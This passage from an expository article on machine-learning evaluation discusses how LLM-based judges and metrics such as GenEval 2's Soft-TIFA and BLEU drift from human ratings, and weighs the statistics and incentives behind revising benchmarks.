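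This test can detect that a judge has changed, but it can't show whether the judge has become worse. For example, the new Qwen and Gemma judges separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old versions. Developers need human ratings to tell whether a change is an improvement or a fault. They may also need to adapt the rest of the metric to the new model, since Ryan and colleagues found that metrics optimised with one language model did worse when run with another.

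### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

GenEval was saturated and its scores were wrong, so Kamath and colleagues replaced both the prompts and the scorer. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts built from templates. Each prompt combines 3 to 10 "atoms", which are objects (up to three kinds), numbers, colours, materials, positions and actions. Human raters found that the best generator got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts, which leaves plenty of room for progress.

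The new scorer, Soft-TIFA, uses one question per atom, built from the templates that produced the prompt. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" there are seven questions, such as how many bicycles the image contains. Qwen3-VL, a model that can read images, gives a probability for each correct answer. In one example, the image had the wrong number of bicycles and the wrong number of cows, so two probabilities were almost 0 and the other five were 0.99. Their arithmetic mean is 0.71, which estimates the share of atoms that are right. Their geometric mean (the seventh root of their product) is 0.01, which estimates whether every atom is right, because a single very low probability pulls it down sharply.

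Kamath and colleagues validated the whole-prompt score with AUROC, the chance that a correct image scores higher than an incorrect one. Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, and VQAScore, which asks one question about the entire prompt, reached 92.4%. Most of the lead came from images made with rewritten prompts, where Soft-TIFA reached 94.4% and VQAScore 90.5%. On the original prompts, the scores were 94.2% and 93.5%. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, VQAScore was slightly ahead.

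These figures are inflated because the prompts vary so much in difficulty. Averaged over the eight generators, people judged 43% of images correct for prompts with three atoms and 1% for prompts with ten. A sentinel that ignored the image and gave shorter prompts higher scores would have an AUROC of about 79%. That is a fairer baseline for Soft-TIFA than the 50% expected from guessing.

The level of the scores is a bigger problem, as the results for the four newest generators show (in percent):

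| Generator | Atoms, people | Atoms, Soft-TIFA | Whole prompts, people | Whole prompts, Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 70.9 | 16.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

The atom score is within 2 points of the human one for all four, and it ranks all eight generators in the same order as people do. The whole-prompt score is 6 to 14 points too high. It also widens Gemini's lead over Qwen-Image from 4.2 points in the human scores to 10.8, so by the first condition above it already needed recalibration when it was released. One cause is the geometric mean. If the model gives six atoms a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, the image scores 0.51, although people would count the prompt as failed. Scores for individual skills can also be too low. Soft-TIFA scored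 actions such as "chasing" at 31.4, while people scored them at 65.0.

Kamath and colleagues expect Soft-TIFA to drift from human judgement more slowly than VQAScore, because an unfamiliar image style may affect a model's answer to a simple question about one object less than its answer to a question about a complicated scene. Their comparison of underlying models of different ages supports this, but it covers only generators released by late 2025.

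Later evidence is mixed. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) tested both metrics on six image collections with public human ratings. Soft-TIFA had the higher Spearman correlation on four, including GenEval's images (0.60 against 0.51). Its correlation was lower on GenAI-Bench (0.48 against 0.55) and slightly lower on the TIFA collection. Outside GenEval 2 there are no templates to supply the questions, which may explain the lower results. The researchers' own trained scorer, DynEval-4B, beat Soft-TIFA on four of the six collections.

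Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *WeGenBench* that an image can pass every question on any checklist and still look unnatural or illogical as a whole. They therefore pair a checklist with a second scorer that reviews the entire image. Before using this scorer, they compared candidate versions with human ratings to choose one. Another precaution is to have a second model answer the same questions, as *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) does with Soft-TIFA. This can reveal a fault in one model's answers but not in the questions.

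The same paper measured how much Soft-TIFA's whole-prompt score varies by chance. For one generator, the standard error was 1.2 points even with four images per prompt. Two versions of that generator would have to differ by about 3.3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### The attempt to retire BLEU

After years of criticism of BLEU, the organisers of WMT's 2022 evaluation gave their report the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU". The report, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), compared 20 metrics with translation ratings that the organisers had collected from experts. BLEU came 19th by weighted average rank across 201 settings, which differed in language pair, type of text, grouping of outputs and correlation measure. Trained metrics did better than word-matching ones on all four types of text (news, social media, online shopping and conversations).

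The organisers also made the test harder by adding translations that a program had selected from many candidates by their metric scores. They did this because researchers need metrics that can judge better translations than today's systems produce. Few audits include such translations, although doing so may give early warning of drift.

The appeal had little visible effect on how often researchers report BLEU. Yang and colleagues found BLEU in 81.5% of translation papers from 2020 to 2025. Some of those papers predate the appeal, but BLEU was still the most common metric for translation in 2025. COMET, a trained metric, has been second since 2022. Yang and colleagues call this persistence "metric inertia". They think it occurs partly because older datasets typically supply a single reference translation, and researchers can quickly and easily calculate a repeatable score from it.

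Many papers that report BLEU also report newer metrics, so reporting it doesn't always mean relying on it. BLEU also still has some use, since it beat GPT-4.1 on single passages in the 2025 results. But GPT-4.1 was better at ranking whole systems, which is what most papers use BLEU for. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping metrics like BLEU as secondary baselines next to one that compares meaning. That seems right, since a BLEU score still connects a new system to two decades of published results, but a one-point gain should no longer count as evidence of a better translation.

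### The case against revising

Scores on a new metric can't be compared with earlier results, such as 36% for one generator on GenEval 2 with 90% for another on GenEval. A field that changed its benchmark every year could not measure progress. Version numbers at least prevent people from mixing the scores by accident, if they cover the prompts, the scorer and the underlying model. If only the scorer changes, developers only need to run the new scorer on saved outputs of old models to restore the comparison. If the test items change, the old models have to run again, and their owners may have withdrawn them. It therefore helps to test several models on both versions while they are still available, as Kamath and colleagues did with eight generators. They also advise against using closed models such as GPT-4o as scorers, because a vendor can change or remove them.

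Small audits cause false alarms. Suppose a metric has no error on average but disagrees with raters on 15% of outputs, and developers revise it whenever they observe a gap of more than 3 points. With 100 rated outputs, they would revise it 44% of the time by chance alone. With 640, they would do so 5% of the time for one model, but auditing eight models would still produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. Requiring the whole confidence interval to lie beyond 3 points avoids nearly all of these false alarms but misses some real drift. With 640 outputs, a true gap of 6 points would trigger a revision only about half the time. A sensible compromise is to treat the first alarm as a reason to rate a fresh sample.

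A replacement may also look good only because developers fitted it to the last set of human ratings. Suppose 20 candidate metrics each judge 85% of outputs correctly, and developers pick the one that does best on 200 rated outputs. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the winner will appear to be right about 90% of the time. The remedy is to withhold some human ratings until the choice is final, then compare the old and new metrics on those. Newer metrics don't always do better in such comparisons. In WMT's 2022 test, two trained metrics from 2020 ranked above several of the new 2022 entries.

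Anyone whose model scores badly on a metric also has a motive to call it outdated. Mun and colleagues treat GenEval as a secondary benchmark because of its drift and saturation, and rely on GenEval 2 instead. Their reasons are good, but their method also scored lower on GenEval than two competing methods. They handled this well by publishing the GenEval scores unchanged next to the audit. Because of this conflict of interest, a benchmark's developers should decide whether to revise it using conditions they published in advance.
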